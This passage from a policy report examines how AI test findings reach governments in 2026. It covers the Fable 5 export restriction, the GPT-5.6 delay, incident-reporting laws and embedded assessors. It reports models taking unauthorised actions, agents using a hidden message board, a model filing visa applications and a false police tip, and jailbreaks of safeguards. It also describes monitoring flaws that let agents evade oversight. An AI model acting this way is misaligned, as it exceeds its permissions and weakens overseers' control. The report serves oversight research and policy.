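Developers also respond to findings about behaviour. On 3 August AISI told OpenAI about the unauthorised actions in its July tests, six days after discovering them and one day before publishing its account. OpenAI then said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on safer ways to run such tests. Ticong reported that Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some outside cyber evaluations. A pause is sensible after such an accident, but it also makes outsiders less likely to find the next problem.

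CAISI rarely appears in the 2026 record of fixes. Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 included a section on CAISI's hacking tests. The GPT-5.6 card has no such section, although CAISI tested that model before its general release.

The GPT-5.6 card is poor evidence that CAISI's work prompted no fixes. It came out in July, after officials had told CAISI to pause its own reports and the June executive order had introduced nondisclosure requirements. Secrecy is therefore at least as likely to explain why the card reports no such fixes as CAISI having found nothing new.

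### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The best evidence on whether test results influence governments comes from two American decisions in June 2026. One took Anthropic's newest models off the market, and the other delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
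| 25 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that the government will approve early customers for GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on both Anthropic models |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a general release after further CAISI tests |
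| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Government testers had access to Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. As far as is publicly known, neither government objected to the launch.

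Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter meant Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out all its customers.

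The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* points out that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but never one this broad. The government published neither the order nor its reasons for it.

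A warning from Amazon prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5.

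Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem. But it named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could have contradicted the company if its comparison was wrong.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed off the market. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials could know who its users were. Fortune (2026) took the decision as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology widely available, even with Anthropic's limits on it.

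Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. In a letter described in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days.

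Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. This voluntary commitment would bring some internal findings to the government, but it is about what users do with a model and would not clearly cover a model that misbehaves during the company's own work.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the action against Anthropic, and had let the White House preview what the model could do. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked for a limited release. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

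AISI's results support that description of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it twice. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it.

Altman wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The company complied but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

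CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release came 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and that the government's technical capabilities were "impressive". Altman did not say what the changes were, and he had good reason to be polite about officials who would also see OpenAI's next model.

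The delay of GPT-5.6 is one of the better examples of a developer sharing information early enough for officials to act on it. OpenAI showed officials a powerful model before its release, officials asked for a delay, and testing continued while only selected customers had access. But the information was about the model's capabilities, many of which OpenAI was about to advertise anyway. No public account mentions OpenAI telling officials about the message board that its staff had noticed in May, although its discussions with them took place at about the same time.

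### How much the tests counted

Transformer reported that CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in either decision. Chris Fall, its director at the time, received a briefing on the Anthropic model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence, and the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the President, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, and Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access.

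In the official account, technical evidence played a larger role. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said other departments had not needed to review the letter.

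These accounts can be reconciled if CAISI supplied an assessment that senior officials then used or ignored for their own reasons. Kessler did not say what CAISI had concluded before 12 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI has tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Officials either imposed the ban despite that view or, if CAISI reached it later, acted before its assessment was complete. In either case, the tests probably did more to end the restrictions than to start them.

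CAISI has not published its own account, so the public knows its opinion of Fable 5 only from the company that makes the model.

The treatment of the two companies also suggests that the severity of the findings was not decisive. Forkast noted the contrast between the narrow jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market and AISI's apparently more serious ones, which did not stop the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which make the comparison more exact:

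| Criterion | Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Not far, by Anthropic's account | Further, since the model kept its hacking ability |
| How many kinds of task it works on | Few | Many |
| How much effort an attack would take | Not known | Not known, though testers often needed only hours |
| How easily others could discover it | Not known | Probably harder without AISI's special access |

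On the first two criteria, the findings about GPT-5.6 look worse. But there are innocent explanations for the difference in treatment. OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks before its general launch, while Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of Amazon's technique. American officials may not have known about AISI's results, and they had delayed GPT-5.6 too. Still, as Anthropic wrote, governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act. Without one, a developer can't predict how officials will respond to a bad result.

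Politics also influenced the wider policy. Sacks publicly criticised the restrictions, warning that they departed from the President's strategy for winning the AI race. Weeks earlier, Trump had withdrawn a draft executive order on AI and cyber security hours before a planned signing, reportedly at Sacks's urging. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that one of Sacks's arguments was that developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Sacks was thus using the existence of testing as a reason for the government to do less. Trump still signed an order in June.

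### CAISI's leaders and the White House

CAISI would have struggled to press its findings on ministers and advisers in 2026 because its leadership kept changing. Collin Burns was removed in April, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Fall resigned as head after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

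On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the planned transfer to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

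The informal reporting to the White House that ABC News described in November makes political interference harder to detect, because outsiders can't easily tell who asked for a change to a report. Cairncross had also helped halt CAISI's public reports, so the critics' worry about muted findings has some basis.

The argument for moving CAISI closer is that it had some independence in June and few people listened. Cairncross acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cyber security, and his office helped request the delay of GPT-5.6. An official in that position could make better decisions with experienced testers nearby. Their warnings might also reach the President's advisers sooner than through NIST and the Commerce Department.

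The change is less certain to bring more money, since Congress sets CAISI's budget. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, ten times its yearly funding from Congress, but its sponsors have not introduced it. Members of Congress who want to know why the reports stopped may be reluctant to increase a more secretive CAISI's budget.

OpenAI's June policy paper asked for CAISI, a civilian agency, to oversee the safety of frontier models, while the White House gave the National Security Agency the central role in evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A civilian agency can usually say more in public, but the NSA has more influence over military and intelligence decisions.

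### AISI's links to ministers and security agencies

AISI is also close to the centre of government, as its move to the Cabinet Office and Jade Leung's work for the Prime Minister show. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as its interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their computer systems and can use AISI's results without waiting for a new law.

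Closeness to political leaders therefore doesn't have to stop a testing body from publishing. AISI has kept publishing reports on named American models, including some that embarrassed the developers or the institute itself. Unlike CAISI, it doesn't depend on developers that its own government is trying to help win a race with China.

Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across its government than CAISI did, but the public record contains no case in which a British minister restricted or delayed a model because of an AISI result. When the institute finds a serious weakness, the British government can warn its own agencies and ask the company to fix it. If the company refuses, the government has few options beyond persuasion and publicity.

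### Officials with no duty to act

No known law in either country requires an official who learns of a dangerous model from a government test to act. CAISI can inform the Commerce Secretary, and AISI can inform a minister, but neither recipient has to reply, record a decision or explain why nothing happened.

The White House has disclaimed responsibility for releases. After the press reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", an official told Solender and Curi that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Yet Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Officials can therefore stop a model's release without being accountable for the models they allow.

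A warning that reaches such officials is still more useful than one that stays inside the company. They can prepare defences, question the developer or tell another agency, and they sometimes act within days, as they did in June. How much more useful it is depends on how often they act when the developer does not.

Suppose a developer deals properly with 70 of every 100 warning signs, and officials know about the other 30. If officials act on one in ten of those 30, 73 of the 100 get a response. If officials had to formally consider all 30 and acted on half, the total would be 85. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a developer is least likely to share the findings it is least willing to fix.

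If officials receive a warning and ignore it, the model goes on sale or stays in internal use, just as it would have if they had never received the warning. The public may even be worse off if people assume that a government test means someone has dealt with the problem. The main remaining benefit is a record, if the testers made one, that a later minister, inspector or parliamentary committee could find.

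Bills in Congress would change this only a little. The AI Security and Innovation Act would help protect CAISI from a hostile administration, but the centre's work would stay much the same. The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to use a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

A duty to act on every alarming result could lead officials to overreact. Anthropic warned that if governments withdrew models over every narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. A duty to assess each serious finding by a deadline and give the developer written reasons would be less drastic. It would also be close to what Anthropic asked for when it said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

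Even officials who want to act may lack a suitable power when the danger comes from a company's internal use of a model. The letter to Anthropic worked because customers around the world had access to the models. If CAISI learned that an unreleased model was deceiving the engineers who used it, a similar letter could bar the company's foreign employees from using the model, but its American employees could keep using it.

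## Reporting duties and assessors inside companies

Testers have to infer from a model's behaviour what its developer's staff may already know. A government could instead require the developer to report it, or outside assessors could work inside the company, where they can read its logs and question its engineers. The United States took some steps towards both in the autumn of 2026.

### The visa applications

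On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had applied for visas. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not broken into any government system.

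On 18 July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

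Anthropic told the White House that it had discovered the incidents in late September. The State Department learned of the May application at least 130 days after the model submitted it, but Anthropic's staff had probably known about it for only about two weeks by then. A duty to report could have shortened those two weeks, but only better monitoring could have shortened the months before them, because a company can't report something its staff haven't noticed.

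The company found the problem in its own records without any government test, told the department, and published an account the next day.

### The White House's demand

President Trump had set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in late September. On 9 October its leaders responded to Anthropic's disclosure with a statement to all AI companies. They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". The task force also told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the public and the affected organisations.

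The statement did not define an incident, cite a law or set a penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

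金融界, a Chinese financial news site, reported that task force officials had advised agencies on 12 November to limit enforcement over cyber security incidents for at least the next 12 months. An unnamed official said that the old standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing important information. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) also describes advice to regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyber-attacks.

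A Reuters story on the same meeting, The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), describes a narrower discussion of how critical infrastructure providers could give details of attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force may have discussed relief for both these providers and AI developers, but how much protection a developer would get is uncertain.

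There is a good argument for leniency, because a company could reasonably fear that its own report would become evidence against it. Days after the White House's September accord with developers, the Federal Trade Commission signalled that it might take legal action over unsafe AI products. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. A government can forgive incidents that companies report promptly and still punish failure to report, but the task force has proposed only the forgiveness.

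The law that protects companies when they share cyber security information expires in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Unless Congress renews it, developers will have less legal cover for telling the government about threats.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers to make two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

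The first duty requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. This American rule comes closest to addressing the gap in pre-release testing, since it applies even if the company never sells the model. But the company decides which staff observations go into the summary.

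The law exempts these summaries from California's public records act, so the public doesn't learn what developers found. Developers must publish a general account of how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The second duty covers critical safety incidents, which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

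- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. Only the fourth resembles an early warning, and it applies only if the developer judges that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

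These thresholds help explain why California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The visa applications would probably not have qualified either, since nobody was hurt and the model was not deceiving Anthropic.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline is useful only for events serious enough to meet that definition. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must publish a yearly report but need not publish what each company tells it.

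California's office will also publish yearly figures from 2027, without company names. It may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. A report about a dangerous model could therefore reach CAISI without any test, although the office doesn't have to send it there.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If managers leave a finding about such a danger out of the quarterly summary, an engineer covered by the law can still report it.

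California is still deciding how to apply the act. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

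A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, sets the deadlines. They run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| Kind of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

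The code also requires developers to give the AI Office a model report for every model it covers, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The report contains their risk assessment and test results, and is normally due by the time they put the model on the European market. Independent outside evaluators must also have tested the model, with some exceptions. An internal finding could reach the AI Office through the report even if nobody had been harmed. The public gets at most a summary of the report, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Incident reports stay confidential.

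A company has to submit a model report only if it releases the model, so the AI Office may hear nothing about a model that stays inside the company. Meta has not signed the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It is unclear whether OpenAI did so before its public announcement on 21 July. If it did, the AI Office learned of OpenAI's role before the public. OpenAI had no clear duty to tell any American authority.

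### Under-reporting

A reporting duty works only if the company recognises that an event is reportable and is willing to report it. In early July, OpenAI's incident leaders did not know that agents had been using a message board, so even an honest report would have left it out. A company that does not want to report an event can interpret the definition of a reportable event narrowly, and a regulator that has never heard of the event has no reason to question that interpretation.

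The regulator may also be unable to check the reports it receives. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. GovAI found that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation either, and do not ensure that other developers learn from the incident.

GovAI recommends extending the reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends specifying the data that developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. It suggests encouraging candour by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early.

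Requiring companies to report near misses would capture the kind of warning sign that the current laws don't cover, but there could be very many. When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in about one task in 1,600. At that rate, a developer whose staff ran a million such tasks a month would have more than 600 cases to report. An emergency office with few AI specialists could not investigate them all, so a workable rule would need to define near misses more narrowly or let companies group similar cases.

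### How embedded assessment works

An assessor inside a company doesn't have to wait for the company to decide that something is reportable. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its employees, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one flaw that METR found. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR considered the flaw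 very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so testers who received only a copy of the model would almost certainly have missed it.

METR later took part in a three-week review at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October 2026, reported gaps that could let an internal agent avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The review was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach. It examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, so the public learned of these weaknesses 93 days later.

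The six-day investigation shows how limited access can hinder even assessors working on site. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could, however, ask OpenAI's staff how the company had assembled the data, and request a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate.

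### The proposal of September 2026

Charnock and colleagues want to turn these short reviews into a permanent arrangement. They recommend that assessors get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If the company refuses a request for information, it should give the assessors a specific reason.

The assessors would cover at least three subjects:

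- Monitoring: whether the company's systems notice harmful behaviour by its internal agents, and whether staff then follow up.
- Security controls and permissions: what the agents may do, and whether they can get around the limits.
- Alignment: whether models deceive people or cheat on tasks at any stage, from training onwards.

The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from it, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The assessors would say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a reply saying which recommendations it would adopt.

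Serious or unresolved concerns would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or a similar body. A government would hear of them privately only if these steps failed, and the paper proposes adding this last step as the practice matures. A government would therefore usually learn of a problem from the same report as the public, whereas in testing by AISI or CAISI the government learns first and the public may never find out.

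Employee-like access has a limit, because an assessor will miss the same things a well-placed employee misses. At OpenAI in June, an assessor who relied on the incident team would not have known about the message board, but one who searched the agents' logs might have found it. The proposal would allow such a search, since it gives assessors access to systems and logs as well as people.

### Promises, auditors and bills

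The companies have shown unusual support for the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to ongoing embedded assessment, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week METR investigation, which the two organisations can extend. It also plans to publish regular findings about its models' behaviour beyond those in its system cards, with criteria for what to report and when.

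These are promises, and a company under pressure could interpret them narrowly or drop them. The White House accord has the same weakness. Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. But according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have independent audits every year. An audit of whether a company follows its own rules could still miss a dangerous behaviour that the rules don't mention.

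A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would therefore combine the access of an embedded assessor with the legal power that CAISI lacks. But the public might learn less than under the voluntary proposal, because the findings would go to a government that stopped CAISI's public reports in June. The bill has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

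### Security, cost and capture

Letting outsiders into a frontier developer creates security risks, because they may overhear conversations about unrelated research or leave with knowledge that a competitor would pay for. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, logs of what assessors look at, and checks on material that leaves the building. They also argue, plausibly, that working on site can be safer than remote testing, which may require the company to send passwords and model access over the internet. The comparison depends on how deep the access is, since ordinary testing through an interface exposes much less.

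Company lawyers may worry about assessment more than security staff do. A company can be forced to disclose a report that records a failure in a lawsuit, as when a judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessment remains voluntary, only the companies that allow it take on this risk.

The supply of qualified people may be the biggest constraint. METR used one person for the Anthropic review. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had four permanent assessors, the industry would need 24 specialists, many of whom would have to come from organisations that now test models before release. The expense to the companies is probably small, especially if assessors find a flaw before it causes an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach caused great cost and delays to its research.

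Capture is harder to prevent, because assessors who spend months in an office come to like their colleagues and may hope to work there one day or fear losing access. American law bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work at banks they have supervised, and a similar rule could apply here. The proposal also leaves editorial control with the assessors, but one of the protections it discusses for developers, an exit clause, could let a company withdraw before the assessors publish. A company could use the clause when the findings were worst, much as it can withhold its most alarming model from government testers.

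### The invented case under each route

In the hypothetical case, staff notice on day 0 that a model looks for ways around its restrictions. Government testers get the model on day 120, the company releases it on day 150, and the testers publish on day 160.

Under the state laws, the company would first have to decide whether the behaviour was a critical safety incident. If the model had deceived its developers in a sufficiently alarming way, the company would have to report it to California by day 15 and to New York by day 3. If the model had only tried a forbidden workaround, neither state would get an incident report. California's office might still learn of the behaviour from the quarterly summary, by day 90 if the company follows the standard schedule. The European AI Office would not get an incident report, since nobody was harmed, but the company might describe the behaviour in its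 model report around day 150.

With embedded assessors, when the public learns of a finding depends on when the next report is due. Suppose staff tell the assessors at once, and the assessors need 30 days to check the finding and let the company review their text. If reports come out every 90 days and the finding is equally likely to come at any point in that cycle, the public would learn of it 30 to 120 days later, or 75 days on average. That may be optimistic, given how long METR's report on OpenAI took to appear.

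| Route | Government learns | Public learns | If the company never releases or submits the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Day 120 to 148 | Day 160 | Nobody outside learns |
| State incident report | Day 3 or 15, if the behaviour counts | At most through yearly figures | No change |
| California internal-use summary | By day 90, if the company mentions it | Never | No change |
| EU model report | Around day 150, if the company mentions it | Possibly a summary | Probably nobody outside learns |
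| Embedded assessment | Day 30 to 120, from the public report | Day 30 to 120 | No change |

Most of these routes would warn a government before the testers received the model. But the two earliest dates apply only if the behaviour meets a definition that most early warning signs would not meet. If the behaviour counted as neither deceptive nor harmful, California's summary would be the only American legal duty in the table that could bring it to a government's attention, and the company could satisfy that duty with a sentence too general to act on. Only embedded assessment would give the public a full account while the model was still in internal use, and so far it exists only where a developer has invited the assessors in.
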